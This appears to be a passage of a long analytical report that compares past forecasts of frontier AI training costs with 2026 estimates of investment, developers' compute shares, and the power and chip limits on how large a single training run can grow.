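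One of their smaller calculations has proved more accurate than the trend line. They estimated that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. OpenAI built a quite different model, but their compute figure was within a factor of two of the later estimate for the actual GPT-4.

### Slower growth in the forecasts of 2023

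Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) kept Cotra's threshold, which it put at $233 billion, and re-estimated when a training run would reach it. Across 124 AI systems, the cost of the final training run had grown about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, starting from $3.27 million for Google's Minerva, the most expensive run in the dataset, the cost would reach the threshold in 2032.

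The report's best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. It assumed a $380 million training run in 2025 and growth of only 1.6-fold a year after that, because costs had grown more slowly among the largest models and the author expected further slowing. The author stated that some of these adjustments were based on intuition.

Both versions have been fairly accurate so far. The best guess implies a run of about $600 million in 2026, which is inside the range for Astra. The simple extrapolation implies about $370 million, a little below the range, but its accuracy is partly luck. It started from the cost of Minerva, which was much too low because GPT-4 had already cost twelve times as much, and a growth rate that was too high offset most of that error. The two versions will be easier to tell apart later because they reach the same ceiling eight years apart.

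Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). His point was that spending growth would have to stop somewhere below that level. He told Meyer that to justify spending 1% of GDP on a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

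The date can be reproduced from a growth rate that Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI gave Meyer. He said costs were roughly tripling each year, with compute growing fourfold and efficiency 1.3-fold. If GPT-4's $40 million cost triples every year, it passes 1% of US GDP in about 2031 and all of US GDP in about 2035. Epoch AI's own extrapolation, which Sevilla called naive, reached $140 billion by 2030. That extrapolation implies $1.7 billion for 2026, two to four times what Astra cost, so the largest runs have already fallen behind a tripling trend.

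In Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, also from 2023, spending jumps once people recognise how valuable AI has become, instead of growing at a steady rate. The timing therefore depends on what AI can do rather than on the date, which is more realistic but makes the forecast harder to score. Spending since then fits the idea only loosely. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown as fast as one would expect after such a jump, but the cost of the largest single training run has grown much more slowly. Companies that recognise AI's value may spend most of the extra money on experiments and on serving customers.

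### The larger sums of 2024

In early 2024, newspapers reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion for chips. The blogger Scott Alexander responded with a rough extrapolation to show why someone might want that much. Each GPT had cost between 25 and 100 times as much as the one before, so he multiplied by about 30 per generation. He started from $2.5 billion for GPT-5, a figure he called extremely unreliable, and got $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7.

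Alexander's model numbers count jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whatever OpenAI calls the model. His GPT-5 is one such jump beyond GPT-4 and his GPT-6 is two, so OpenAI's actual GPT-6 Astra is slightly short of his GPT-5. Including experiments, Astra's compute probably cost $1 billion to $2 billion, somewhat less than his $2.5 billion estimate for GPT-5. His figure for GPT-6 is also plausible as an amortised cost, since a run two jumps beyond GPT-4 would cost about $60 billion to $120 billion at 2026 prices. But the cluster for that run would cost $800 billion to $1.6 trillion.

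He compared AI investment to an epidemic, which grows if each case causes more than one new case and otherwise dies out. Spending keeps rising if each generation of AI impresses investors enough to pay for the next or makes the next one cheaper to build, and stalls if not. He thought GPT-8 was impossible unless GPT-7 helped build it or made the economy much larger. He did not propose a ceiling on spending as a share of world output.

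Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* a few months later. He expected the cost of the largest training cluster to grow about tenfold every two years, from tens of billions of dollars in 2026 to hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than $1 trillion in 2030. A trillion dollars would be about 0.7% of world output in 2030, based on IMF projections. He was forecasting what companies would actually build, and thought they could finance it.

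His forecast for 2026, a cluster with about a million H100-equivalents and a gigawatt of power, was fairly accurate. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are both roughly that size, though no developer is known to have used all of either for one run. Astra's cluster was about a quarter of the size he expected, and it cost $6 billion to $12.5 billion. The $1 trillion cluster he forecast for later will be harder to reach, since it would cost nearly thirty times as much as New Carlisle.

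In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) reached smaller figures for single runs and a much gloomier conclusion. He started from the models of late 2023 and applied the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues had measured, about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single model would cost $60 billion to train in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. He considered the 2035 figure implausible. The 2030 figure corresponds to about $1.5 billion in 2026, including experiments and staff, which is close to the actual cost of Astra with those same items included.

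Martens also extrapolated the cost of the infrastructure behind the models, from $800 million for GPT-4 to $500 billion in 2030. For five competing companies, the total would be $2.5 trillion. That is 1.7% of the $143 trillion he projects for world GDP, not the 7% he states. The 7% appears to be the share of world investment, which he puts at $36 trillion. His figure for 2035, 160% of world GDP, follows from his assumptions but is impossible.

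Unlike the others, Martens based his limit on the returns to AI investment. He assumed that digital companies make up 10% of the economy and together invest $1 trillion in AI, and that this raises productivity by 3% in the other 90%, which increases total output by 2.7%. If the digital companies capture half of that gain, they recover the $1 trillion only if the economy is at least about $74 trillion, roughly the combined GDP of the advanced economies. He therefore called $1 trillion a credible "choke-point". That is about 0.8% of world output in 2026, but it covers the whole industry's investment rather than one training run.

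The calculation could put the limit much too low, because it compares the investment with only one year of higher output, and a productivity gain can last for many years. If the gain and the hardware both lasted five years, the same reasoning would allow about $5 trillion. His original limit would stand if companies had to spend the $1 trillion again every year to keep the gain.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo can support

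The 1% figure depends heavily on two government programmes, and the sources disagree about what those programmes cost:

| Source | Manhattan Project, share of US GDP | Apollo, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | 1% | 0.5% |
| Lohn and Musser | | 2.2% |
| Berg and Ho | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Carey's figure for the Manhattan Project is its total cost over three years, which was $2 billion, or nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945, according to his source. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI article, instead uses the project's share of GDP in its peak year.

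The figure of 2.2% of GDP for Apollo must be a mistake. By Carey's figures, NASA spent $4.5 billion in 1966, when US GDP was $815 billion, and 2.2% of GDP would have been $18 billion, four times NASA's budget. The 2.2% may be a share of federal spending that somebody copied as a share of GDP. The error hardly affects Lohn and Musser's dates, because a trend that doubles every 3.4 months quadruples in about seven months.

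The Manhattan Project and Apollo took between 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP in their peak years, less than the 1% ceiling that forecasters based on them. But a cluster's capital cost can be spread over several years of construction, so a programme's total cost is the fairer comparison. That total was about 1% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and more for Apollo, which lasted about a decade.

Berg and Ho considered what the US government could do if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Apollo program at its peak. That would be about $244 billion a year, or about $730 billion over three years, equal to 2.2% of US GDP in 2026. They concluded that the government could pay for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. They assumed ample political support and weren't predicting that such a project would happen.

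A more serious problem with these precedents is that neither government programme earned any revenue. Companies that invest in AI expect a profit, and people will put far more money into a project if they expect it to be profitable. Martens notes that the world puts about 27% of its output into investment of all kinds. The blog post *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts AI infrastructure at 1.6% of US GDP, already above its figures for the Manhattan Project (0.9%) and Apollo (0.7%). If AI earns enough, 1% is therefore too low a ceiling on the industry's total investment.

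For a single training run, the need for a return can just as easily lower the ceiling. The US government wanted an atomic bomb before Germany had one, and would have paid for it without expecting any revenue. It could also give the project first claim on scarce materials. A company has to convince shareholders and lenders, who may leave after one disappointing model. Investment is also split among competing companies, so an industry that invests 2% of GDP might never put 1% into one cluster. Cotra thought companies were more likely to underspend than overspend, relative to what was rational, because they might not be able to raise the capital.

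Rivalry between states could make AI spending more like the Manhattan Project. Martens argues that the United States and China are in an arms race that neither can abandon under any circumstances, and that companies keep investing partly because they fear missing out. If governments took over the spending, public programmes like that one would be better precedents than they are now.

### Errors in the growth rate and errors in the ceiling

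The next table extends each forecast's growth assumption to 2026. Astra's amortised cost of $0.45 billion to $0.9 billion is the right comparison for every forecast except Aschenbrenner's, which is for the cluster's capital cost.

| Forecast | Ceiling or reference point | Yearly growth in cost | When spending reaches it | Implied cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 1% of US GDP | 5- to 8-fold | 2023 or 2024 | Over $8 trillion |
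| Cotra, 2020 | 1% of largest country's GDP | 1.4-fold | Early or mid-2040s | $1.4 billion |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | US GDP | 8- to 12-fold | 2026 or 2027 | Over $6 trillion |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 1.1-fold | | $40 million |
| Epoch AI, 2023, extrapolation | 1% of US GDP | 3.1-fold | 2032 | $370 million |
| Epoch AI, 2023, best guess | 1% of US GDP | 1.6-fold | 2040 | $600 million |
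| Sevilla, 2024 | None | 3-fold | | $1.7 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | $1 trillion cluster | 3.2-fold | 2030 | Tens of billions |
| Martens, 2024 | $1 trillion of AI investment | 2.5-fold | About 2030 | $1.5 billion |

The biggest errors all came from wrong growth rates. Carey's and Lohn and Musser's trend lines were too high by factors of thousands, and the superforecasters' predictions were too low by a factor of at least ten. Carey and Lohn and Musser deserve some credit because they extended the trend to show that it couldn't last. But their dates are useless as forecasts of when money will run out, since the trend ended while training was still cheap.

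With growth that fast, making Carey's ceiling ten times higher would have moved his date by little more than a year. At the 1.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's best guess, the same change moves the date by five years, so an error in the ceiling matters much more now than it did in 2018.

Carey's $20 billion limit for private companies is the most clearly wrong of the ceilings. The amortised cost of a single run is still below it, but companies are willing to raise far more than that for a single site such as New Carlisle. Carey based the limit on what Amazon and Google were then spending on research. Cotra based hers on how much a company could borrow against its market value, which has held up better because it let the limit rise as investors became more optimistic.

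Nobody has yet tested the 1% ceiling. One per cent of US GDP is $326 billion, about nine times the cost of New Carlisle. If the cost of the largest site keeps growing by a factor of 2 to 3 each year, a single site will cost more than that in 2029 or 2030, over a decade before a training run would under Cotra's assumptions.

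## How much of world output AI investment takes now, and how much of it reaches one training run

Companies will invest about $1 trillion in AI in 2026, or 0.8% of world output, and very little of it will go into any one model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide when the run began. Training runs could therefore grow much larger without more total investment if one developer used a larger share of the world's AI chips. But even a run of Astra's length on all the AI chips operating at that time would have used only 64 times Astra's compute, slightly less than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

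### What the trillion-dollar estimate counts

The most detailed estimate for 2026, from the bank Goldman Sachs, puts worldwide AI investment at $1.019 trillion, according to Financial Express (2026). The more commonly quoted figure, $794 billion, is the total planned capital spending of the American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

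Goldman's economists added investment by private companies and by AI-related companies outside the United States, many of them Asian. They subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, because they think nearly all the growth since then has gone into AI. They used the locations of announced projects to assign investment to countries. This puts $581 billion in the United States and $438 billion elsewhere. The usual figure of $794 billion is therefore about $200 billion too low for the world and about $200 billion too high for the United States.

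The published components do not clearly show the subtraction. Goldman puts hyperscalers' investment at $529 billion in the United States and $233 billion abroad, for a total of $762 billion, only $32 billion less than the usual figure. But hyperscalers were already spending about $165 billion a year in 2023, according to a series from the investment firm Apollo. If the subtraction should have been about that large, the worldwide total is closer to $900 billion. Goldman may also be counting more companies as hyperscalers than the usual figure includes.

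Goldman also got about $1 trillion from two other methods. One compared the profits of companies that supply the AI build-out with forecasts analysts had made in 2022. The other used official investment and trade data. Hardware sales provide a further check. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and world capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Another year at that rate would add 32 million. Dividing $1.019 trillion by 32 million gives about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, within the $25,000 to $50,000 that recent data centres have cost. The estimate is probably right to within a few tens of per cent.

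### Why the published percentages differ

Published figures for the share of output going to AI range from under 1% to over 4%, mostly because people divide different things by different things:

| Investment in 2026 | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI, worldwide, $1,019 billion | World output, purchasing power parity | 0.5% |
| AI, worldwide, $1,019 billion | World output, market exchange rates | 0.8% |
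| AI, located in the United States, $581 billion | US GDP | 1.8% |
| All hyperscaler spending, worldwide, $794 billion | US GDP | 2.4% |
| AI, worldwide, $1,019 billion | US GDP | 3.1% |

The same trillion dollars is 0.8% of world output and 3.1% of US GDP. Goldman gives 0.9% for the world, which implies world output of about $113 trillion, well below the IMF's $128 trillion.

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, divides the hyperscalers' worldwide spending by US GDP. Asianet Newsable reports that the share in his series rises from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and that analysts' forecasts imply about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029, roughly double the 2025 share. These figures overstate the share of US GDP spent on AI because some of the spending is unrelated to AI and, on Goldman's split, about 30% of it takes place abroad. But they also leave out spending by anyone other than the hyperscalers.

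The highest figures for AI investment usually come from the US national accounts, where investment in information-processing equipment and software is between 4% and 5% of GDP. That category includes office laptops, hospital scanners and payroll software, most of which companies would have bought without AI. It also leaves out data-centre buildings, which the accounts classify as structures. The category is useful for studying how technology spending affects growth, but it is a poor measure of compute purchases.

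For headroom the relevant figure is 0.8%, since it compares worldwide investment with worldwide output at the exchange rates at which people buy chips.

### Railways, telecoms and housing

Slok compares AI with two earlier American booms. Hyperscaler spending is set to rise by 2.5 percentage points of GDP between 2023 and 2027, while housing investment rose by 2.2 points before the financial crisis and telecoms investment by 0.4 points in the late 1990s. This makes AI look like the largest of the three. But Americans built those houses in the United States, whereas the hyperscalers build data centres all over the world. Applying Goldman's 69% US share to the AI figures makes the comparison fairer:

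| Boom | Peak share of US GDP | Rise during the boom, points | Fastest rise, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, late 1990s | | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Housing, to 2005 | 6.6% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Hyperscalers' worldwide spending, to 2027 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| Their spending in the United States, to 2027 | 2.2% | 1.7 | 0.6 |

On this basis the AI boom is smaller than the housing boom, though still slightly faster. The rise is a better measure than the peak because most of the 6.6% was ordinary construction, which Americans do every year, while there was hardly any AI investment before the boom.

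At the height of Britain's railway boom in 1847, companies spent about 7% of national income on building lines, about four times the 1.8% of US GDP invested in AI within the United States. Goldman estimates that investment in earlier technology build-outs peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. It expects AI investment in 2028 to reach 2.8% of US GDP, which is within that range, and 1.4% of world output, which is below it.

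These comparisons suggest that an economy can put several per cent of its output into a new technology for a few years, but they are weaker evidence that it can keep doing so. Railway cuttings from the 1840s are still in use, while AI chips go out of date within a few years, so investors have to keep spending to maintain the same capacity. Booms can also end abruptly. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008, and Slok warns that AI spending could fall as fast as it has risen. Even halving that spending would set training compute back by only about a sixth of a step.

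### How much compute the frontier developers use

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But owners rent out many of their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses, regardless of who owns it.

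To turn these numbers into shares, one also needs the world total. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, some were still in transit or waiting for installation. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
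| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share rises to 51%. Because of this delay, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's share as a range of 10% to 15%.

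The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia products as everyone else. A separate calculation based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million chips, within 6% of the first estimate.

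There is less evidence for the other companies. The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. Google has said that its cloud business takes about half of its machine-learning compute, but not how much goes to DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's total is between one-third and two-thirds. Meta uses perhaps half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

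That kind of work accounts for some of the remaining 60% or so of world compute. Other likely users are smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly available models, and people working on images, robotics or biology. A frontier developer can't simply take over this capacity, because much of it is committed under long contracts or already profitable for its owner.

### From one developer's compute to one run

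Developers divide their compute between research and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, which includes training, and $1.8 billion on serving users. In 2025 it spent about $8 billion on each. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had few paying customers, put 79% and 95% of their compute spending into research and development. As a developer gains customers, it seems to need a larger share of its compute to serve them.

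Only a small part of research spending pays for the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on these runs in 2024, or 10% of its research and development total. The other 90% went to experiments, generating training data and basic research. Training runs for released models therefore took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year.

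That 7% is a yearly average, but the size of a run depends on how many chips a developer can use at once. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Its capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to nearly 390,000 over that year, so it had perhaps 200,000 in the summer. The run would have used between 20% and 50% of the company's chips while it lasted.

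Astra took a much smaller share, with its 250,000 H100-equivalents making up about 14% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and even less by the time the run finished. OpenAI's compute had grown faster than its largest run, and the extra chips went to experiments and customers. Similarly, *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 as part of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, predicted that the leading company of 2027 would put only about 20% of its compute into training runs and 35% into research experiments.

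OpenAI has 11% of the world's AI compute, and Astra used 14% of that, or about 1.6% of the world total. Astra's cluster cost around 1% of one year's AI investment.

### Could one run use a quarter of the world's chips?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that a single run could use 26% of the available stock of AI chips, with a range from 16% to 40%. Its judgement that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030 relies partly on this assumption, but the largest known run of 2026 used about one-sixteenth of the assumed share.

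The 26% is the product of two guesses. Epoch AI estimated that Google, the company with the most chips, had about 33% of the world's stock, and that a company could put 80% of its chips into one run. The 80% assumes that a developer uses as much compute to serve last year's model as it took to train that model. If training compute grows fourfold each year, this year's training uses four units of compute for every unit used for serving, or 80% of the total.

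Neither guess closely matches what developers do. Google now owns about a quarter of world compute, but DeepMind uses only about 10% of the world total, because Google rents out many of its chips and needs others for search and advertising. The 80% guess leaves no room for experiments, which at OpenAI take far more compute than final runs. It also assumes that serving users takes a small part of the total, but at OpenAI it took half in 2025.

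Other runs were also far below the range. Even if xAI trained Grok 4 on all 200,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, it used about 3% of the AI compute sold by the start of 2025. GPT-4.5 used between 1% and 7% of the stock of AI compute that Epoch AI estimated for early 2024. The largest runs have used a few per cent throughout, with no sign of a rise towards 26%.

In defence of the assumption, Epoch AI was asking what a determined company could do, and Google could do it. Google had around 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. A run on all of them would be 16 times as large as Astra. To free the chips, Google would have to shut off its cloud customers (including Anthropic) and stop using AI for search and advertising for several months. A government might order that in an emergency, but shareholders would not accept it. If a developer with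 OpenAI's 11% share of world compute put half of it into one run, that would be a more realistic maximum, using 5% or 6% of the world's stock and 3.5 times Astra's compute.

### When the frontier developers have absorbed the industry

Josh You argues more broadly in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that a developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the total rises, and that share can't exceed 100%. Once the leading developers use nearly all of the world's compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

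OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share rises by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five.

In general, the time until a group of developers has absorbed everything is:

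years = ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ industry's growth)

The figure for the industry's growth has fallen since You wrote in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept up their pace. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and because chips are getting cheaper, that should buy roughly four times the capacity. If both companies grow fourfold a year from their combined 18% share at the end of 2025, and the industry grows 2.6-fold, they will hold all of the industry's capacity by late 2029. If all five leading developers grew that fast, they would together hold all of it by early 2028.

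After that point, fourfold growth would need a matching increase in chip production. You writes that capital expenditure would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If anything, this understates the growth needed. If compute per dollar improves by 30% to 45% a year, steady fourfold growth requires spending to grow by a factor of 2.8 to 3.1 a year. Investment would then be $21 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030, or 14% to 19% of world output, which is more than half the share that now goes to all investment. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

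You doesn't expect progress to stop when this happens. Companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips for several years, each new generation of chips is better, and researchers can keep training new models on the compute they have. Absorption is also unlikely to go smoothly all the way to 100%. As the leading developers bid for chips that others are using, they raise the price, and the hourly cost of renting a GPU had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when You wrote. Some of their growth also just moves compute from one leading developer to another. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This raised Anthropic's share of world compute but not the combined share of the five, because SpaceXAI had been using those chips itself.

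The largest training runs could keep growing at the same pace after growth in a developer's total compute slows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total. Astra's numbers give a similar answer. If OpenAI's total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, fivefold growth in its largest runs would double their share of its chips each year. That share would rise from 14% to half in a little under two years.

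### The headroom from each route

Training runs can also grow while annual investment stays the same. By Goldman's count, companies had invested only about $0.8 trillion in AI by the end of 2025, so most of the hardware that the current rate of spending will pay for has not been built yet. If they keep investing $1.02 trillion a year and hardware lasts four years, the total cost of the hardware in use will level off at about $4.1 trillion. At $25,000 to $50,000 each, that would buy 82 million to 163 million H100-equivalents, or 5 to 10 times as many as were running at the end of 2025.

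The table compares this with the other two routes (a larger share of the world's compute and a larger share of world output). In each row, only one factor changes, and everything else, including the price of compute and the length of the run, stays as it was for Astra.

| Change | Times Astra's compute | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| *Larger share of the world's compute* | | |
| OpenAI puts half its compute into one run | 3.5 | 0.3 |
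| A developer has 40% of world compute and puts half into one run | 13 | 0.6 |
| One run uses 26% of world compute | 17 | 0.7 |
| One run uses all of it | 64 | 1.0 |
| *Same yearly investment* | | |
| $1.02 trillion a year until the stock levels off | 5 to 10 | 0.4 to 0.55 |
| *Larger share of world output* | | |
| Goldman's forecast for 2028 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| US investment reaches 5% of US GDP, the rest of the world's stays the same | 2.0 | 0.2 |
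| World investment reaches 5% of world output | 6.3 | 0.4 |

Training compute has more room to grow through concentration in one run than through a rise in AI's share of output. The last row is also the least plausible, because the historical peaks of 2% to 5% occurred in individual countries. For the whole world to reach 5%, countries such as India and Germany would need to have the same boom as the United States. If the United States alone reached 5%, world AI investment would only double.

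A developer could come to use 40% of the world's compute and put half of that into one run. The world's stock of compute could also grow sevenfold at today's rate of investment, then double in an American boom. Because these effects multiply, the run would use about 180 times Astra's compute, or 1.2 steps more. Its cluster would have some 45 million H100-equivalents and cost $1.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion, roughly 1% to 2% of one year's world output. Many forecasters have applied a 1% ceiling to the economy of one country. A single cluster costing 1% of world output would cost more than the whole world is investing in AI in 2026.

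Each of these gains can happen only once, so they would keep training compute growing for a limited time. If compute per dollar improves by 45% a year and the largest runs grow threefold a year, as they have since GPT-4, a factor of 180 would be used up in about seven years. At fivefold growth it would be used up in about four, roughly the time the stock of hardware would take to level off.

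## Power, chips, data and time as limits on what money can buy

At 2026 prices, 1% of world output would pay for a cluster that needs 34 to 40 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than thirty times what the largest AI data centre can draw today. No developer could buy such a cluster soon, because the power plants, transformers and memory factories it requires don't exist yet and take years to build. Until about 2030, physical supply will probably limit the cost of a cluster for a single run to between 0.1% and 0.5% of world output, whatever investors are willing to pay. Money can relieve most of these shortages within about five years, so they mainly delay a run that costs 1% of output.

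### Why the price of compute rises when buyers hurry

The headroom formula assumes that twice the money buys twice the chips. This is roughly true for a buyer with a small share of the market. But chip factories can't raise their output much within a year, so a very large buyer has to outbid other buyers.

Prices for older chips show how tight the market has been. They normally fall as better chips arrive, but Chiam, Xie and Wang reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026) that rents were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), which were almost two generations old. They thought Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had grown by $6 billion in February alone, would have grown even faster with more compute.

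Higher prices have so far had little effect on how many steps a fixed budget can buy. The 30% rise in GPU rents in 2026 removes 0.06 of a step, and even a doubling would remove only a sixth of a step. The larger problem is that some inputs can't be bought in the necessary quantity at any price until someone builds more capacity.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow: electrical power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (the unavoidable delay in passing results between chips). It judged a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030.

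| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, FLOP | Steps from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Power at linked sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| All four together, best guess | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 |

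The joint estimate, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, is near the bottom of most of these ranges because a run has to satisfy all the constraints at once. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. It expected the cluster for such a run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would pay for it.

### Power

Epoch AI's calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. The chip itself draws 700 watts, but its share of the servers, network and cooling raises that to 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. It needs much less than 5,000 times the power, for three reasons. If operations per watt keep improving by 28% a year, chips will be about four times as efficient by 2030. Training in 8-bit arithmetic saves another factor of two. Epoch AI also expected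 runs to become three times as long, which uses the same energy but spreads it over more days. The result is:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW.

A calculation based on 2026 hardware gives nearly the same answer. New Carlisle, with 1.1 GW, could complete a run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time would take 95 times as much power, or 105 GW. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and training for 216 days would cut this to 24 GW. Leading chips now gain about 40% in efficiency each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and four more years at that rate would reduce the requirement to 6.3 GW. Without the longer run and the lower precision, it would still be 27 GW.

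A single site probably can't supply the higher figure by 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one campus could get 1 to 5 GW by then, and thought more than 10 GW unlikely even for a group of sites on one local grid. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had connections for about 5 GW in total at the time. Only 27 American power plants had a capacity above 2.5 GW, and their owners had already committed much of the output to other customers.

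Construction since then fits that range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028, but the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is due to reach only 2.3 GW by then. Another site could still overtake Fairwater, since companies have built some of the largest sites in under two years.

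A developer that needs more power than one site can offer could train at several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of text, and the sites exchange their adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop around the United States, each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds because of the speed of light in glass. A 300-day run would still have time for 240 million exchanges, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The links would also need far more capacity than a single switch provides, but Epoch AI considered that capacity cheap compared with the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Linking whole campuses is still uncommon and has not yet happened at the largest scale.

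For the linked network, Epoch AI assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030 and that other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It then gave one training run 26% of this, the high share questioned in the previous section, or about 8 GW.

The assumption about total capacity, which implied 50 GW of growth in six years, now looks too cautious. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*, the research firm SynMax expects developers to complete more than 20 GW in 2027 alone. That is one of the lower forecasts, and others are in the high thirties. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, now expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, about 60% more than it projected in 2024 (Blanford and Wilson, *Powering Intelligence*).

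*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, forecasts that the power needs of the largest training runs will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 GW in 2030, when AI as a whole could plausibly use more than 100 GW worldwide. Astra fits this forecast. It used 250,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the capacity Epoch AI projected for Abilene in November 2026, when the site could draw 824 MW, so the run probably used about 200 MW. Growth at the forecast rates would raise that to between 5 and 14 GW by 2030. Epoch AI warns that it did not model whether anyone can supply this much power, and that the upper end is especially doubtful.

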